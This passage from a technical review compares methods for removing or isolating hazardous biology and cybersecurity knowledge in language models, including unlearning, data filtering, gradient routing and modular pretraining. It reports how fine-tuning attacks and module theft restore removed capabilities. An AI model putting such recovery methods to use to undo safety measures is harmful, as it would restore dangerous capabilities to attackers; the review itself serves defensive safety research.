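importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where importance is usually the average size of the neuron's activation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron's average activation is 0.6 on computer code and 0.2 on general text, its score for code is about 3. If both averages are 0.6, the score is about 1. The method deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculates the scores in case other neurons have taken over, and repeats.

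Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to remove coding ability. In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, they could cut accuracy at predicting code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. Cutting code accuracy by 80% reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. If hazardous biology resembles Python in this respect, it will also be harder to separate from ordinary biology than the result for code and general text suggests.

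They also found that models trained with dropout were generally easier to separate, although they had expected dropout to create more redundancy.

As a control, the researchers deleted the same fraction of neurons at random. This control is necessary because random deletion can also hurt performance on one kind of text more than the other. When the task was reversed, so that the model had to forget general text and keep code, some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random deletion.

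Pruning deletes parts of a model without training it, so if it works better than random deletion, that is fairly direct evidence that the capability is localized. But Pochinkov and Schoots judged that retraining would take too many resources, and did not test whether the removal lasts. Sondej and Yang cite work by Lo and others in which models quickly relearned deleted concepts by reusing neurons with similar meanings, so a capability can be localized enough to delete and still be easy to restore.

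### MUDMAN: avoiding conflicts between weights

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to make unlearning last by anticipating relearning. Each round of their method has five steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on the forget set, so that the knowledge is active in the copy.
2. Calculate which weight changes would make the copy worse on the forget set.
3. Scale these changes to a fixed total size, because they otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds.
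4. Discard every change that would hurt performance on the retain set.
5. Apply the remaining changes to the original model.

If forgetting requires raising weights A and B and lowering C, while retention favours raising A and lowering B and C, MUDMAN changes A and C but leaves B unchanged. The set of permitted weights can change at every step, so the method doesn't search for a fixed region. It only assumes that there are always enough weights that forgetting and retention would move in the same direction.

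After relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also anticipates relearning. The tests covered Python and molecular biology, in models with up to about 1 billion weights. Removing step 4 hurt the results most. The team compared its mask with no mask, but not with a random one. If the two sets of desired changes were unrelated, their signs would agree for about half of the weights, so a fair control would freeze a random half. Without that control, the results support MUDMAN's way of avoiding damage but do not show that the weights it changes hold the knowledge.

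The team also found that unlearning worked best in the first weight matrices of each MLP, which determine whether its neurons are active. They suggest this is because an inactive neuron receives no training signal and so can't relearn. If so, the neuron's output weights may still contain the knowledge, and MUDMAN may suppress it unusually durably rather than removing it. They recommend Deeb and Roger's test to settle the question.

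### CIR: leaving out common directions

Sondej and Yang observe that unlearning one fact damages others. In their example, making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also made it unlearn that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. The two sentences produce similar activations, so most of the change affects what they have in common, such as the idea of a capital. Later training on other facts can repair this shared part, which brings back both answers.

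CIR therefore removes the common part before it calculates the changes:

1. Run the forget text through the model and record the activations entering each MLP and the gradients returning to it. The gradients measure how changes in the MLP's output would affect the unlearning objective.
2. Find the average activation and the 24 directions along which the activations vary most. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 directions.
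3. Subtract the components along all of these directions.
4. Calculate the weight changes from what is left.

If an activation has a component of 10 along a common direction and 1 along a rare one, ordinary unlearning mostly changes how the model responds to the common direction. CIR sets the common component to zero and works only with the rare one. This assumes that what distinguishes a fact lies in uncommon directions, even if it is spread over many neurons.

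The team tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions, and retrained the model on different facts from those in the test. The paper reports that CIR reduced accuracy after relearning over 30 times as much as the best baseline, Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original values. The ratio is large partly because the baselines barely reduced accuracy. For example, if a baseline lowers accuracy by half a point, a reduction of 15 points is 30 times as large.

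The scores themselves are more informative. In one set of experiments, the team applied each method to a different block of layers, and measured accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning:

| Layers changed | Circuit Breakers (%) | Circuit Breakers with common directions removed (%) | CIR with its own objective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| 6–12 | 57.2 | 43.7 | 37.4 |
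| 12–18 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 44.5 |
| 18–24 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| 24–30 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 41.0 |

The first two columns of scores use the same objective, so the drop of 4 to 14 points between them comes from removing the common directions. Changing the objective as well lowers accuracy by another 4 to 10 points. The choice of layers hardly matters for Circuit Breakers, but it changes the result by up to 11 points for CIR. This is some evidence that lasting removal depends on location, although the pattern isn't simple, because the second-best block is at the opposite end of the model from the best.

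The evidence for localization in particular directions is weaker. Sondej and Yang varied the number of directions they removed, and found that directions calculated from the forget text worked better than those from other text. But they report no control with random directions. They also measured general damage only by the loss on WikiText, which might not reveal damage to the model's knowledge of textbook virology.

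Sondej and Yang also argue that unlearning fails when it disrupts what the model should retain. In 50 runs, forgetting survived relearning if it occurred before the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, but later forgetting was usually reversible. Deeb and Roger had allowed retain accuracy to fall by up to 5%, which could explain why so much knowledge returned. However, Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest that fitted the pattern, so it needs testing on new runs. They also expect CIR to work less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the relevant directions may be common in ordinary text.

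### MANSU: surviving compression

Sadhu and colleagues designed MANSU to make removal survive 4-bit compression. It first estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the right answers, a method called circuit attribution, and uses these estimates to choose the five MLP layers that matter most for the forget set. It then applies unlearning only to those layers and avoids the weights most important for retention. Finally, it enlarges any change too small to survive rounding.

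Unlike most work on unlearning, the paper includes controls with other layers. These are the results for WMDP biology in Llama-3.1-8B, where the original model scored 76.3% on WMDP biology and 60.3% on MMLU:

| Layers changed | Before compression (%) | After compression (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen by attribution | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| Five random layers | 50.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
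| Five with the lowest attribution | 55.1 | 57.9 | 45.1 |

Removal from the chosen layers caused more forgetting and much less general damage than removal from the random layers, which is evidence that attribution found a better place to intervene. But the team tried only one random set, so chance could explain part of the gap. Removal from the random layers also survived compression, so survival alone is not evidence that the right layers were chosen.

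Localization doesn't seem to be necessary for removal to survive compression either. NPO, which can change all the weights, scored 44.3% before compression and 42.3% after, with 56.3% on MMLU. These results are only slightly worse than MANSU's, even though NPO uses neither attribution nor enlarged changes.

As further evidence that MANSU erases knowledge rather than suppressing it, Sadhu and colleagues repeat the attribution after unlearning and calculate how much the contributions within the original circuit have changed. The change was 1.14 for MANSU and 0.74 for the random layers, where 0 means that the circuit is intact. This comparison is biased towards MANSU because MANSU changes the layers being measured. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored even higher, at 1.43, but reduced MMLU to 29.5%. Sadhu and colleagues use a second measure, of changes outside the circuit, to identify such general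 damage, but neither measure shows whether the knowledge would return with further training. They did not run a relearning test, and because the biology score after compression was 39%, it is unclear how much knowledge was still left to remove.

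## Training a model so that the capability can be taken out

A developer who has not yet trained the model can use isolation, which means choosing a region of the model in advance and controlling training so that the hazardous knowledge is stored there. The developer then doesn't have to search for the region. But some of the knowledge may still be stored elsewhere, and the model's general ability may come to depend on the region.

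The developer could instead leave hazardous documents out of the training data. Building a removable region is worthwhile only if it beats this filtering in some respect, so filtering is the natural baseline.

### What data filtering achieves

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They built a filter with two stages:

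1. Keywords: a language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training.
2. Classifier: a smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and lets through those it judges harmless.

The "strong" filter removed every document the keywords flagged. The "weak" filter added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

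The filtered models scored at about chance on the WMDP questions shown without the answer options, and the team found no loss of ability outside biology. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after training by methods such as Circuit Breakers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not improve the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

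This resistance is still modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien's team notes that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect high-quality hazardous text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The models were also weak, since the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology. A stronger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from harmless material.

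Filtered models could also use hazardous information in the prompt, as the earlier comparison with and without paper abstracts showed. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and put the hazardous information in the prompt. The ability to use information in the prompt can be useful when a model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of hazardous documents.

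The main practical difficulty is deciding what to filter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier has 44% precision at 98% recall, so 56 of every 100 documents it marks as hazardous are harmless, and it misses 2 of every 100 hazardous ones. At these rates, filtering a collection that contains a million hazardous documents would remove about 1.2 million harmless documents and leave 20,000 hazardous ones. Changing the classifier's threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

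### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the error. Gradient routing adds a mask *m*. In its simplest form, the update is

change in weight = −learning rate × *m* × gradient

where *m* depends on both the weight and the text. If *m* is 1, the weight learns from that text, and if it is 0, the weight stays as it is. Boglioni and colleagues used the same idea to plant personal details in known weights.

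Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method and a way to use it for removal, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add new neurons to chosen layers of an untrained model.
2. Route: train the model on everything, but on selected tokens of the forget text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, if necessary to below zero. The new neurons then do most of the learning.
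3. Ablate: delete the new neurons and fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair any damage.

They tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories had labels, the method removed the topic better than data filtering did. They also applied the method to a model with 700 million weights.

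Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov's team published in December 2025, changes where the mask applies. Cloud's team blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. That also alters the gradients of weights further back, and it still lets forget text change some weights outside the region. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets those outside the region to zero. In the main experiment, the region was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The developer divides the training text into three groups:

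| Training text | Switched off while the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Nothing | Only the region |
| Labelled as retain | The region | Everything outside the region |
| Unlabelled | Nothing | All |

One training rule prevents labelled hazardous text from changing weights outside a designated region of the model. A second rule trains the model on general tasks without using that region, so that it can still perform them once the region is removed. After training, the developer sets the region's weights to zero.

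### Absorption

In practice, much of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous documents still ends up in the region, even though the rule for unlabelled text means these documents can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

A toy case shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model gives the right answer when its support reaches 2, and that support is *r* + *s*, where *r* comes from a weight in the region and *s* from a weight outside it. Unlabelled text raises both equally until the total is 2. If both start at 0, they end at 1 each, and deleting the region leaves half the support. But if labelled text has already raised *r* to 1.8, the unlabelled text adds only the missing 0.2. Then *r* ends at 1.9 and *s* at 0.1, so deleting the region leaves support of only 0.1. A filter that missed the same unlabelled text would produce a model with the full support of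 2.

Cloud's team found an early sign of absorption in a model with 303 million weights. In most of the layers, they routed what the model learned about predicting the word "California" into a single entry of the list of numbers that passes between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas", "Florida" and "Sacramento", none of which the team had routed. Absorbing related material helps if it comes from hazardous documents that the developer missed, but the region may also absorb knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, such as the contents of virology textbooks.

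Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish came to 144 million tokens, so the leakage was

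965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

A filter that misses the same text has 100% leakage by definition. Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Spanish is an easy target because it shares far less vocabulary with English than pathogen enhancement shares with vaccine research. The cause of the low leakage is also uncertain. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the region much more than English text did, as absorption predicts, but it changed the other weights almost as much as English did. Shilov's team suggests that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

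### Removing biology from a small model

For a more realistic test, Shilov's team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels to identify it. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

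At any level of performance on other subjects, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. It was also better at medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model, which was not trained on articles on those subjects. The SGTM model therefore seems to have learned from these articles while keeping much of their biology inside the region.

General performance suffered slightly. An ordinary model could have reached the same level with 6% less training compute, according to one part of the paper, or 5% less, according to another.

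The team then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

SGTM's slight lead over the weak filter may come from general damage to the model rather than better removal. SGTM recovered at the same pace in the later stages as a weakly filtered model that started with similar general performance. So removal with SGTM lasted about as long as removal by leaving the biology articles out of the training data.

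The model was too small to produce meaningful scores on WMDP, so all these results measure how well it predicts text. Hazardous text is probably much rarer in real training data than biology text is on Wikipedia, so the region would have less to learn from.

### One module for each domain

A developer may want to keep hazardous knowledge available to some users, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory or attack methods for a security team. Filtering the training data requires training a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects.

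Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get all the combinations from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds several small MLPs, called modules, to the main MLP in each layer, with one module for each domain. Unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the modules have no router. The label on the text determines which one is active:

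- On text from a domain, the main model and that domain's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the main model learns from it only some of the time.
- On general text, the main model predicts and learns, usually alone. Occasionally a random module joins in, so that the main model learns to work whether or not modules are present.

Deleting a module removes the model's capability in that module's domain. Four modules allow 16 (2⁴) configurations, and the team tested six: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

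The main results use a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.8 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. In a test with children's stories, GRAM's average ratio was 0.95 on topics whose modules were on and 0.77 on topics whose modules were off. Separately filtered models scored 0.96 and 0.78. The scores for missing topics are high because all the stories use similar language, so a model can predict much of a story about aliens without training on one.

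GRAM lets hazardous text change the main model some of the time because the main model then learns more useful things from it. The developer chooses how often, and the stories show what this costs:

| How often the main model learns from domain text | Module on | Module off | Module off, then fine-tuned on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

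If the main model always learns from the text, the knowledge is no longer confined to the module, and fine-tuning restores nearly all of it. Roland's team recommends a setting of 30–50%.

They then trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers. The four domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. GRAM scored about the same as separately filtered models on general text, on the domains meant to be kept and on those meant to be removed. The filtered models needed five times as much training compute because each of the five configurations compared required its own run.

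#### A simpler rival

GRAM's closest competitor combines filtering with LoRA, a standard technique for fine-tuning a model by adding a small set of weights called an adapter. The developer trains the main model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains one adapter for each domain. In most of Roland's experiments with realistic data, this did about as well as GRAM for the same training compute. In principle, it also has the advantage of no leakage, because the main model is never trained on hazardous text if the labels are right.

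GRAM's modules worked well together even though the team had never trained them that way, whereas switching on all four adapters together lowered performance in every domain. GRAM also did better when labels were missing. The team removed the labels from half of the data and treated the unlabelled part as general text for filtering and LoRA. With every domain removed, GRAM's compute ratio on those domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. The tradeoff was a small loss on general text, where GRAM scored 0.96 and the alternatives scored 0.99.

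This is the best evidence that absorption works on realistic subjects, but labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as hazardous methods described in the vocabulary of another field. The module may also be least likely to absorb those documents. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the open questions.

#### Does it work better in larger models?

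The team repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping only virology. Compute ratios on the removed domains fell as the models grew, both before and after fine-tuning. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. Roland and colleagues conclude that isolation improves with scale.

Part of the improvement after fine-tuning comes from how the attack was set up. The team fine-tuned every model on about 0.5 million tokens from each domain, regardless of the model's size. That was about a fifth of the text the smallest model had originally seen from the domain, but about 0.2% for the largest. As the team acknowledges, the attack therefore became weaker relative to the knowledge being restored as models grew. The attack on the 800-million-weight model used far less text than the 92 million tokens needed to restore biology to Shilov's much smaller SGTM model.

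The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, so it can fall even as larger models learn more about the removed domains. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at predicting hazardous text. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger needs to measure its absolute performance.

Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team left that to future work. In a July 2026 summary, it described the research as preliminary and said that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not used the method in production models.

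### Removing sources instead of subjects

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a similar design for a different purpose. Its models, called NULLs, let a developer remove the influence of one source, such as a newspaper article whose publisher objects to its use.

NULLs share neurons because giving each of millions of sources its own module would be impossible. Each layer of the main model has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. For each source, a random number generator seeded with the source's name picks 100 neurons from the pool to activate. The team trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. On average, a neuron in the pool serves 75,000 articles, but two articles share only about one of their 100 neurons.

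The developer doesn't have to label which facts are specific to an article. Updates from other articles keep disturbing the shared neurons, so the neurons reserved for an article learn its unusual facts first. Once those neurons predict a fact correctly, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from. Facts that appear in many articles keep updating the shared neurons and end up stored there.

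When the team replaced an article's set of neurons with the most similar article's set, the model lost most facts found only in the first article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same way.

Keeping knowledge that also appears in other sources is a drawback when that knowledge is hazardous. A dangerous technique described in 20 papers would remain in the model after the removal of any one of them. The developer would have to treat all the hazardous documents as a single source, which brings back the problem of labelling them. Ghosal's team similarly treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, alongside 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' neurons turned off, the model relearned Harry Potter about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the books, whereas fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning within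 ten steps.

In these tests, the neurons were inactive but still in the model file. If the model were released openly, anyone who knew the source's name and the random number generator could switch them back on. Ghosal and colleagues explain that a developer can permanently set the neurons to zero, but they tested only the reversible version.

### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

All of these methods require training from scratch. Developers have already spent large sums on models that contain hazardous knowledge, and they would prefer to separate it afterwards. Jin and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with a method called REX, which works on mixture-of-experts models:

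1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text, by the largest margin. Add copies of them to the layer, and weaken the originals by multiplying their output by a factor such as 0.5.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the original ones, with the new experts switched off. Both kinds also train the router, with extra penalties that push it to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text away from them.
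3. Delete the new experts, then use RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge that remains.
4. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model as an assistant, and delete them again before public release.

The second step relies on the original experts forgetting the hazardous knowledge they already contain. Jin's team expects that knowledge to fade because training on general text does not reinforce it.

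The team tested three models. In Qwen3.5, which scored 83.2% on WMDP biology, REX reduced the score to 32.4%. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, the public version scored 42.8%. For comparison, the team tried nine unlearning methods. RMU achieved the lowest score of those that left the model usable, at 44.1%, but the same fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%. The recovery fractions, meaning the share of the lost score that came back, are:

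REX: (42.8 − 32.4) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 10.4 / 50.8 = 0.20

RMU: (78.3 − 44.1) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 34.2 / 39.1 = 0.87

But the REX figure comes from fine-tuning the model with the new experts still attached and then deleting them, which also removes much of what they have relearned. The developer can do this, but people who download the public model don't have those experts. When Jin's team deleted the experts before fine-tuning, the score rose to 63.0%, a recovery fraction of 0.60. That is still better than RMU, and it is the more relevant figure for an open release. The fine-tuning data also excluded the life sciences, so neither figure measures what an attacker could recover by fine-tuning on hazardous papers.

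The results also varied between models. With the new experts attached during fine-tuning, the recovery fraction was 0.17 for Gemma 4 and 0.47 for Intern-S2.

#### How much knowledge did the new experts hold?

The separation was far from complete. Deleting the new experts without the RMU cleanup left Qwen3.5 with a score of 62.9%, so deletion removed only about a third of its margin above chance. The cleanup lowered the score by another 30 points. RMU mainly suppresses knowledge, which may be why so much of it returned when the team fine-tuned the model without the new experts.

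Jin's team instead emphasizes that putting the new experts back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and concludes that these experts store the knowledge. They probably store some of it, but there is another explanation for part of the increase. RMU disturbs the way a few early layers process hazardous text. The new experts take over most of that processing, so putting them back could bypass the disturbance and let later layers use knowledge they already contained. The score of 62.9% before the cleanup shows that the rest of the model still contained a great deal of knowledge.

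To check that the new experts mattered in particular, the team deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, with five different selections. Before the cleanup, these were the results:

| Experts deleted | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| Random original experts | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| New experts | 64.3 | 82.3 |

This control rules out the number of deleted experts as an explanation, but it doesn't account for how active those experts are. That is a serious omission because, after the second step, the router gave the new experts roughly 65–76% of the total weight on hazardous biology text, whereas eight random experts out of the original 256 would typically receive about 1%. A better control would delete original experts that biology text uses heavily and see whether the score falls as far.

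Intern-S2 also lost accuracy in neighbouring subjects. It averaged 68.2% on the MMLU subjects related to biology and health after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% after the RMU cleanup alone. On all other subjects, the two versions differed by only one point. Removing the new experts apparently removed ordinary biology knowledge too, as absorption might lead us to expect.

SGTM's basic rule was also less effective in a model that had already been trained. When Jin's team controlled only which experts learned from hazardous text, deleting the new experts left Intern-S2 at 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full method. The rule keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they had already learned.

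### When routing is worth the trouble

The case for routing is strongest when labels are poor and the neighbouring subjects are valuable. With filtering, the developer must either discard a doubtful document or let the whole model learn from it. With routing, the developer can leave the document unlabelled, and the model can learn the ordinary science in it while the region absorbs much of the rest. The results with Wikipedia and with half of the labels missing support this.

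But routing also needs enough correctly labelled hazardous text. Without it, the region never specializes and doesn't absorb what the model learns from the unlabelled text. A developer who only wants a safe public model can use a crude filter instead. O'Brien's team discarded more than 8% of its documents without measurable harm to general ability, and its classifier used less than 1% of the training compute. On a training run that costs $100 million, SGTM's 6% penalty would be $6 million.

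Routing becomes more attractive if the developer also wants a version with the hazardous knowledge, because filtering then requires a second training run. But adding an adapter to a filtered model is simpler than routing and performed about as well when the labels were good. The evidence that routing is better than this alternative comes mainly from tests with missing labels and tests with several modules in use at once, which Roland's team ran on models with fewer than a billion weights.

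Neither filtering nor routing deals with skills that a model learns from harmless text. Planning experiments, finding faults in a procedure and reading scientific papers all help with dangerous work, and no developer would label the text that teaches these skills as hazardous. Models trained with either method can also use hazardous information in a prompt. Shilov's team expects SGTM to be no better than filtering at preventing this.

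Unlike filtering, routing creates a model with the full capability, which the developer has to guard. If the rest of the model were already public, a thief would need only the module that was held back. The virology module in GRAM's largest model has about 350 million weights, which would fit in a 0.7-gigabyte file at 16 bits per weight. Jin's experiment gives an idea of what such a theft could achieve. The public version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on WMDP biology, and the same model with the missing experts in place scored 81.7%, without any further training. A developer can eliminate the risk of theft by destroying the module after training, but then has no version to give the vaccine laboratory. A filtered model with a separate adapter has the same weakness, because the adapter is also a small file that restores the capability.
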